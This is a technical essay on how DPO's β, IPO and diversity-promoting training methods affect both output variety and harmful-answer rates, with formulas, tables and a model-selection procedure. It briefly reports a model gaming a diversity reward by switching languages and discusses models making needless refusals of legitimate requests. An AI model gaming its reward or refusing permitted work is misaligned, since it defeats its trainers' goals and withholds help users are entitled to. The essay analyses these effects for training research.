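DPO can move past the ideal optimum because its loss can drive the dispreferred answer's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers one answer, the Bradley–Terry model can only fit this with an infinite reward gap between the two answers. The gap is still infinite after dividing by β, so the KL penalty has no effect on the final result.

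People rarely agree unanimously on which of two answers is better, but preference datasets often hide the disagreement. Most pairs have only one label, so disagreement can't show up. Even with three raters who each choose the better answer 80% of the time, all three will agree on about half of the pairs. A slight preference for one good story over another can therefore look as certain in the data as the preference for a refusal over instructions on breaking into an email account. With enough training, DPO would stop the model from producing the losing answer in both cases.

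In practice, training slows down before that happens. The weight DPO gives a pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 once the log-odds have shifted by about $2.9/\beta$, which is 29 for a β of 0.1 and 6 for a β of 0.5. So β still affects the result of a short run, even though it doesn't change where training would eventually end up.

In RLHF, a reward model trained with regularization gives finite scores even when every label agrees, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves in the second stage. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection by skipping the reward model.

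#### IPO's fixed target

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives each pair a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is zero when the log-odds of the preferred answer have risen by exactly $1/(2\beta)$, and it grows again if they rise further. The table shows the ideal share of the dispreferred answer when two answers start out equally likely.

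| β | DPO, all raters agree | IPO, all raters agree | DPO, 55–45 split | IPO, 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 38% | 45% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 27% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 7.6% | 27% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.7% | 12% | 38% |

With IPO, β still limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, even when all the raters agree. At a β of 0.1, IPO nearly removes an answer that everyone rejects but keeps one that 45% of people prefer. Telling these cases apart requires several labels for similar pairs. With one label per pair and no similar pairs to average over, IPO sets the same target for the two good stories as for the refusal and the instructions.

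Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on small problems without a language model. One problem had three answers in a strict order of preference. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on the top answer for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was high.

A finite target can also be too small for safety training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO ranks every pair correctly only if its margin is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias. Suppose a reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give harmful instructions as a particular refusal. At a β of 0.1, IPO improves the refusal's odds against those instructions by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, so the instructions remain almost seven times as likely. The refusal becomes the more likely response only if β is below about 0.07.

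IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. It controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities without keeping each probability near the reference, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. So both refusals in a pair could still lose probability to an answer outside the data. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still describes an IPO version of its safety training, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term.

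### Is a narrower model safer?

The argument for narrowing a model's output is that if the model usually behaves well, its harmful answers are rare, so concentrating probability on the most likely answers should remove them. By this argument, making the model safer means losing some variety, and trying to restore that variety risks bringing the harmful answers back.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) offers the best evidence for this view. Its method rewards a model for low-entropy answers, those it generates with high confidence, and this made the model much better at resisting attacks. Reversing the reward lowered the defence success rate of Llama 3.1 8B to 72.1% and worsened its mathematics and coding. With a related reward for low perplexity, the same model reached 98.7%. The model evidently tended to be less confident in unsafe answers.

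That pattern depends on the model being trained. A model with good safety training may refuse harmful requests confidently and comply with them hesitantly, so rewarding confidence makes it safer. The same reward would make a model that complies confidently more harmful.

Janiak and colleagues tested a model of this second kind. Before any safety training, it gave harmful answers to about 91% of DataAdvisor requests. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 left that rate unchanged but cut the model's combined diversity score on ordinary prompts from 0.469 to 0.135.

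A model can also become safer without its outputs becoming less diverse. At temperature 1.0, DPO removed most of the same model's harmful answers but left its combined diversity score almost unchanged, at 0.474, and barely changed the embedding distance. Janiak and colleagues also tested harm on Qwen2 but give no diversity scores for it, so this result comes from one old model.

A lower β also concentrates probability on harmful answers if the reward model wrongly scores them above safe ones. In the two-prompt example, if the harmful answer scores 0.2 above the safe one, compliance rises from 40% in the reference model to 64% at a β of 0.2 and 83% at 0.1.

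#### Variety on which prompts?

The argument also conflates two kinds of variety. Harm depends on how the model answers harmful prompts, while the variety users value is mostly in answers to legitimate ones. A model that gives everyone the same three story plots can still explain how to break into an email account. In the example, the model becomes safer on the harmful prompt and less varied on the benign one only because the same β applies to both.

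In practice, harmful and harmless prompts are less separate, because the model uses the same weights for both and some requests are ambiguous. A developer can still aim for different behaviour on each kind. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) does this by filtering answers for safety, then building DPO pairs that favour varied ones. Greater variety on harmful prompts has little value in itself, and an entropy bonus can lead to more kinds of harmful answer.

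#### What narrowness does change

When a model's outputs vary less, a user gains less by repeating a request. If a model has a small chance of answering any request harmfully, a user who keeps asking will eventually get harmful answers to most requests. If it always answers the same few requests harmfully and the rest safely, repeating them produces no new failures. But the second model fails every time on those few requests, and a user may still get a harmful answer to one of the others by rewording it.

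*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, the ideal model gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can give. The paper presents this as protection against mode collapse, but the protection is weak, since a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% satisfies the theorem. The theorem applies equally to harmful answers, so the ideal model never entirely removes those that the reference model can give.

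### Few experiments measure both outcomes

The direct test would train models at several values of β and measure harmful answers and benign diversity in each one. Recent experiments come close without combining all three parts:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Instincts* | KL coefficient | Safety and general abilities |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | β in online DPO | Answer quality and KL divergence |
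| *The Viscosity of Logic* | β in DPO | Preference margins and separate capabilities |
| Janiak and colleagues | Training method and temperature, with one β per method | Harm, diversity and other qualities |

The sweep in *Safety Instincts* supports the part of the prediction about harm. The defence success rate rose from 93.6% with a KL coefficient of 0.01 to 98.3% with 0.005 and 99.1% with 0.001. General abilities were best at 0.005 rather than at the safest setting, 0.001.

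*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested online DPO with β from 0.1 down to 0.002. As β fell, the peak quality rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points, though not at every step, and a smoothed estimate of KL divergence rose from 0.061 to 0.887. A developer who looked only at these results would choose the lowest β without knowing how it affected variety or harm.

Other work suggests that β can have irregular effects in real DPO training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) found that capabilities can change abruptly as β changes, in runs that all started from the same checkpoint. Chai's *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* describes the opposite of the usual relationship, in which a low β makes updates too weak to learn from ambiguous pairs and a high β makes the model drift too far. This is possible because β also multiplies DPO's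 gradient, so it affects both the optimum and the speed of learning, and the speed may matter more in a short run.

A team choosing β therefore can't rely on the formula or on another team's value. It could train the same SFT model at five or six values of β, with at least two random seeds each, then measure how often the resulting models give harmful answers, over one attempt and over many, and how diverse their answers to legitimate prompts are. The test should also count needless refusals, which can rise as β falls. If the reward model scores a refusal 0.1 above a helpful answer on a borderline request, and the reference model refuses 5% of the time, the optimal policy refuses 12.5% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 28% at 0.05.

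## How to keep diversity while holding harm down

If no value of β gives both low harm and enough variety, a team can change the objective, the preference pairs or the reward. Most of the methods below make a model's answers more varied, often with a small loss of quality. But only one of the papers introducing them reports harmful-answer rates in its main results, so a team that adopts one of the other methods has to run its own tests for harm.

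### Replacing the KL penalty

The method in *Beyond Reverse KL*, called f-DPO, keeps DPO's pairs and training procedure but replaces reverse KL with another measure of distance from the reference model. Each measure comes from a convex function $f$. If $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big)\big]$$

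For reverse KL, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, which gives ordinary DPO. For forward KL, $f'(u)=-1/u$. Lanchantin and colleagues report that in the f-DPO experiments, reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

Forward KL has the same weakness on harmful prompts in this loss. A pair's loss falls to about 0.05 when the gap between the two implicit rewards reaches 3. If β is 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability doesn't change, reaching that gap with reverse KL requires the dispreferred answer to become about $10^{13}$ times less likely. With forward KL, it only has to become 31 times less likely, so harmful instructions that started at 25% could still have a probability of 0.8% when the loss is nearly zero.

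The f-DPO derivation also covers only divergences under which the ideal model can still give every answer the reference model can, including harmful ones. It excludes the χ² divergence, which allows the ideal model to drop a low-scoring answer completely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes separate work that uses χ² to restrain over-optimization more aggressively.

### Giving variety its own coefficient

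Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients in a method called Soft Preference Learning. The entropy bonus gets $\alpha$, while β weights only the reference term:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)$$

The ideal model is then $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, and the matching loss for preference pairs is

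$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary DPO. Raising $\alpha$ above $\beta$ acts like a higher temperature applied to whole answers. In theory, this keeps the best complete answer the most likely one, which token-by-token temperature doesn't guarantee.

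Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF with Soft Preference Learning, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 and varying $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared it with DPO at sampling temperatures from 1 to 1.5, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO in all nine pairings of these measures. In six of the nine, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Quality fell as $\alpha$ rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, unlike DPO's at temperatures above 1.5.

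The same $\alpha$ applies to harmful and benign prompts, so the conflict between diversity and harm that arose with β remains. In the earlier example with one prompt of each kind, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the share of the less favoured benign answer from 12% to 27%, but also raises compliance with the harmful prompt from 0.003% to 0.55%. Doubling β in ordinary DPO gives the same benign share with slightly less compliance, 0.45%. Soft Preference Learning does better than DPO if the reference model usually complies, because it weakens the reference model's influence. With a reference model that complies 90% of the time, its ideal model would comply 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.7% for DPO with β at 0.2.

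On the hardest school mathematics problems, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's performance with 128. The same effect could make rare harmful answers easier to find, but the results from the main experiments don't include a harmful-answer rate.

### Preferring rare good answers to common poor ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers go into each pair. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Answers whose scores are close to the best form a high-scoring group, and those close to the worst form a low-scoring group. The threshold $\rho$ sets how close they must be, as a percentage of the range between the best and worst scores. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the high group, and the dispreferred answer is the most typical one in the low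 group. Setting $\rho$ to 0% gives ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers, while setting it to 50% puts every answer in one of the two groups.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The diversity score below is the number of different entries divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. For the DivPO models in the table, word frequency was the measure of how unusual an answer was.

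| Training | Diversity | Reward-model quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 0.141 |

Quality barely changed here, but it fell in a story test in which the trained models chose keywords and the original Llama used them to write 16 stories per title. Moving from DPO to DivPO with $\rho$ at 30% raised the number of different words from 708 to 814 and lowered quality from 0.164 to 0.160. At 50%, the number of different words rose to 921 and quality fell to 0.153.

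These gains may depend on training for a narrow task. When Samuel and colleagues trained three models with DivPO on general open-ended prompts, the number of distinct answers changed by 0%, −6% and −4%. They point out that DivPO selects from the model's own answers, so it can't bring back ideas that earlier training has almost eliminated.

The main DivPO paper doesn't test harm, but Samuel and colleagues found that DivPO changed the harmful-answer rate by less than 3 percentage points on each model, which is within the margin of error. Many individual answers still changed on Llama 3.1 8B, where 23 safe answers became harmful and 17 harmful ones became safe.

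### ReDiPO: borrowing ideas from the base model

Samuel and colleagues' method, ReDiPO, takes missing ideas from the base model, which still produces them. It builds ordinary DPO pairs in five steps.

1. The base model and the finished chat model each write 16 answers to every prompt.
2. The chat model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their content.
3. A language-model judge removes unsafe answers. A reward model then removes any answer that scores more than 15% below the chat model's average for that prompt.
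4. The researchers pair answers with similar reward scores. The preferred answer is the one less similar to its nearest neighbour, with diversity defined as $D(y_i)=1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$, where $e_i$ is the answer's embedding.
5. They keep the quarter of pairs with the largest diversity gaps, limit how often any answer appears, and run DPO on the chat model.

The training prompts were about 5,500 ordinary requests for ideas, stories and answers to open questions. The next table shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that allow many good answers, and the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench.

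| Model | Base model | Chat model | After DPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 / 41.3% | 2.6 / 4.2% | 2.6 / 6.3% | 6.0 / 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 / 55.4% | 5.6 / 10.4% | 5.2 / 9.2% | 7.4 / 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 / 52.5% | 5.2 / 22.5% | 3.7 / 36.7% | 7.4 / 19.2% |

ReDiPO recovered more than half of the lost variety on every model. Telling the chat models to give unusual answers raised the counts only to 3.8, 6.3 and 5.2. Quality losses varied by model. Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, and Llama's accuracy on precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%, while Olmo lost almost nothing.

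#### How strong the safety result is

The harmful-answer rate fell on all three models, but each fall is small enough to be chance. The rates imply a test of 240 requests, so Qwen gave 3 fewer harmful answers, Olmo 5 fewer and Llama 8 fewer. Across the three models, 28 harmful answers became safe and 12 safe answers became harmful. If the changes were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but they are not fully independent because all three models were tested on the same requests. This is fair evidence that ReDiPO did not increase harm on this test and weak evidence that it reduced harm.

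The DPO result for Llama shows that the choice of pairs matters even when every training prompt is ordinary. DPO used the same prompts as ReDiPO but preferred whichever answer the reward model rated better at following instructions. After DPO training, Llama gave harmful answers to 40 requests it had previously handled safely, compared with 7 after ReDiPO.

ReDiPO's safety also varied with the prompts and settings. When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen on 5,500 story prompts instead, its harmful-answer rate rose from 4.2% to 7.5%, again within the margin of error. DDPO, an earlier method that gives more weight to pairs with an unusual preferred answer, used human-written stories as its training answers. It raised the rate to 29.6% on the same prompts and gave slightly more variety, with 6.8 distinct answers compared with 5.9.

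The researchers tried nine combinations of two ReDiPO settings on Olmo. The harmful-answer rate ranged from 8.3% to 11.3%, and three combinations did worse than the original 10.4%. The main results use the combination with the lowest rate, so some of Olmo's improvement may be luck.

None of the experiments removes only the safety filter, so its contribution is unknown. The safety filter discarded only 1% to 2% of the answers, presumably because the prompts were harmless. The quality filter then discarded about half of the rest.

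The biggest gap is that Samuel and colleagues didn't test harm over repeated attempts. They measured diversity with ten answers at temperature 1.0, but harm with one greedy answer to each plainly worded request. A more varied model could pass that harm test and still give a harmful answer to someone who asks 50 times. They also didn't test for needless refusals. In one example, the original Llama wrote a named IT worker a friendly marketing email with a link to click, while the ReDiPO version refused. HarmBench classifies the request as harmful, but a model that refuses it might also refuse legitimate marketing requests.

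### Rewarding diversity during reinforcement learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, add diversity to the reward in GRPO. For each prompt, a classifier decides which of the sampled answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity $D_i$ is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is

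$$R_i=r(x,y_i)\times D_i$$

The method, called Darling, therefore favours answers that are both good and different. The table shows its results on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and is adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.1 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.3 | 43.5% |
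| Darling | 5.5 | 55.2% |

Darling kept the original model's variety and improved quality more than GRPO did. Much of the gain in variety came from dropping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless differences in reward. With that division left in, the number of distinct answers was only 3.4.

How the reward measures diversity also matters. When Li and colleagues counted unusual four-word sequences instead of meanings, the model often gamed the reward on mathematics problems by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

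*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to have a standard mode and a diverse mode. In the diverse mode, the system prompt gives the model one of six numbered roles, such as "You are role 1". During GRPO training, each role answers the same prompt, and each answer earns a diversity reward for being far from the nearest of the other five. An answer gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the scores of five answers the starting model gave to the same prompt. Penalties discourage excess length and switching languages. Leaving out the role returns the model to its standard mode.

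When Qwen3 8B answered without reasoning first, the method raised the average embedding distance on four sets of creative and scientific prompts from 0.16 to 0.42. Average accuracy on seven general tests in the standard mode rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Answers to a task that asked for new research ideas became barely more varied. When the model reasoned first, the embedding distance on NoveltyBench tripled, but the quality score there fell from 4.9 to 3.4. Training on the diversity reward alone gave the most varied answers, but accuracy in the diverse mode collapsed.

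The 11 tasks in *Forty Shades of Blue* don't include a harm benchmark, and Li and colleagues' main experiments don't include one either.

### How a diversity reward can favour a harmful answer

A quality reward doesn't reliably stop a diversity reward from promoting harm. Suppose a model answers the request about breaking into an email account eight times, with seven nearly identical refusals and one set of full instructions. The reward model rightly scores the refusals higher, at 0.9 each, than the instructions, at 0.4. But if an answer's diversity is the fraction of the other seven answers it differs from, each refusal gets 1/7 and the instructions get 1.

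| Reward | Each refusal | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Quality × diversity, with zero for unsafe answers | 0.13 | 0 |

Multiplying by diversity ranks the instructions above the refusals, so GRPO would make the instructions more likely. If four of the eight answers were the same instructions, every answer would have a diversity of 4/7, and the refusals would still score higher, at 0.51 against 0.23 for the instructions. The reward therefore favors harmful answers most when they are rare, which is what safety training tries to achieve.

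A quality threshold helps only if harmful answers fall below it. If the starting model usually complies with a request, a threshold based on its own answers will let harmful ones through. DivPO has a similar weakness, because a harmful answer in the high-scoring group may be the most unusual one there and so become the preferred answer.

Giving unsafe answers zero reward fixes the ranking in the example, as long as the safety judge catches them. Harmful answers that the judge misses still get the full diversity bonus because they are rare. Removing the diversity reward is safer on harmful prompts, where variety has little value.

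### Separate settings for harmful and benign prompts

β can also be set separately for harmful and benign prompts. In the two-prompt example, keeping β at 0.1 for the harmful prompt but raising it from 0.1 to 1 for the benign one would increase the probability of the less favoured benign answer from 12% to 45%, without increasing compliance with the harmful prompt.

A team using DPO can preserve diversity while limiting harm by giving safety pairs a lower β than the others. DPO's gradient is proportional to β, so at the start of training a benign pair with a β of 1 would have ten times the weight of a safety pair with a β of 0.1. Dividing each pair's loss by its own β corrects this. In reinforcement learning, the team can use a stronger KL penalty on benign prompts, as Beacon does, and give the diversity reward only on those prompts. SafeDPO and Safe RLHF already treat safety separately from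 helpfulness, so a team could add a diversity term to the helpfulness side.

Separate settings reduce the conflict but don't remove it. The team labels the training prompts, but the finished model has to classify each request without a label. It may refuse a harmless question about killing a Python process, or respond creatively to a disguised harmful request. Training only on benign prompts isn't safe either, as the DPO result for Llama showed, so the training data still needs safety pairs.

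A switch like the one in *Forty Shades of Blue* lets a developer turn variety on only where it is useful. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can also turn it on, so harm tests should cover the model with variety on and off.

### A tuning procedure

Whichever method a team uses, it still has to choose one model from several candidates. It can treat harm, needless refusals and quality as limits, then choose the most diverse candidate $c$ that meets them:

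$$\max_c\;D(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_1(c)\le h_1,\;\;H_{16}(c)\le h_{16},\;\;N(c)\le n,\;\;Q(c)\ge q$$

$H_1$ is the rate of harmful answers with one attempt per request, and $H_{16}$ is the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer in 16 attempts. $N$ is the rate of needless refusals, $Q$ is quality, and $D$ is diversity among good answers.

1. Set the limits before training, along with the judge and the sampling temperature. Otherwise it is tempting to move a limit to save a favourite model.
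2. Audit the pairs. For DPO, remove pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers. Check that any pairs chosen for diversity use benign prompts and contain two safe answers, and include some legitimate requests that sound risky.
3. Train with several values of β from the same SFT model on the same pairs, with at least two random seeds each, and save checkpoints along the way.
4. Sample 16 answers to each test prompt at the temperature users will get. Use harmful requests, safe requests that sound risky, and ordinary open-ended prompts. People should read the answers that the judge flags as harmful.
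5. Discard every checkpoint that exceeds a limit on harm or needless refusals. To allow for chance, compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit.
6. Discard checkpoints whose quality is too low, and choose the most diverse of the rest.
7. Test the chosen checkpoint once on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. The winner of a large comparison has usually had some luck, so its results will tend to be a little worse here.

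Samuel and colleagues chose their ReDiPO checkpoints in a similar way, taking the most diverse one whose quality and safety stayed close enough to the original model's. But they measured safety on ordinary prompts and allowed it to fall by 15 percentage points, so a model could go from 99% safe answers to 84% and still qualify. A fixed limit measured on harmful requests gives much better protection.

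#### An example with four checkpoints

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the procedure. The team tests 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 safe ones. It allows harmful answers to at most 2% of the harmful requests on a single attempt and at most 8% within 16 attempts, and refusals of at most 5% of the safe requests. Quality, the share of comparisons won against the SFT model, must be at least 50%.

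| Checkpoint | β | Harmful, single answer | Harmful within 16 attempts | Needless refusals | Quality | Distinct good answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5% | 14% | 2.0% | 54% | 6.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8% | 5% | 2.5% | 58% | 5.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5% | 4% | 3.5% | 60% | 4.2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.0% | 55% | 2.6 |

Checkpoint A is the most diverse and would pass a test with one answer per request. It fails with 16 answers per request because its harmful answers are spread over many requests, so 14% of requests produce at least one harmful answer.

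Checkpoint D gives the fewest harmful answers, so a team that looked only at harm would have chosen it. But it refuses 9% of legitimate requests, nearly twice the limit, and offers less than half as many distinct good answers as B.

B and C both pass. With 1,000 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for B's rate within 16 attempts runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%, entirely below 8%. C is slightly less harmful and slightly better in quality, but the team decided in advance that anything below the harm limits was acceptable, so it chooses B for its greater variety and tests it on new prompts.

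The choice depends on the limits. If the team had allowed harm on only 3% of requests within 16 attempts, A, B and C would have failed on harm and D on needless refusals. With none of the four values of β acceptable, the team would have had to change the pairs or the rewards before trying again.
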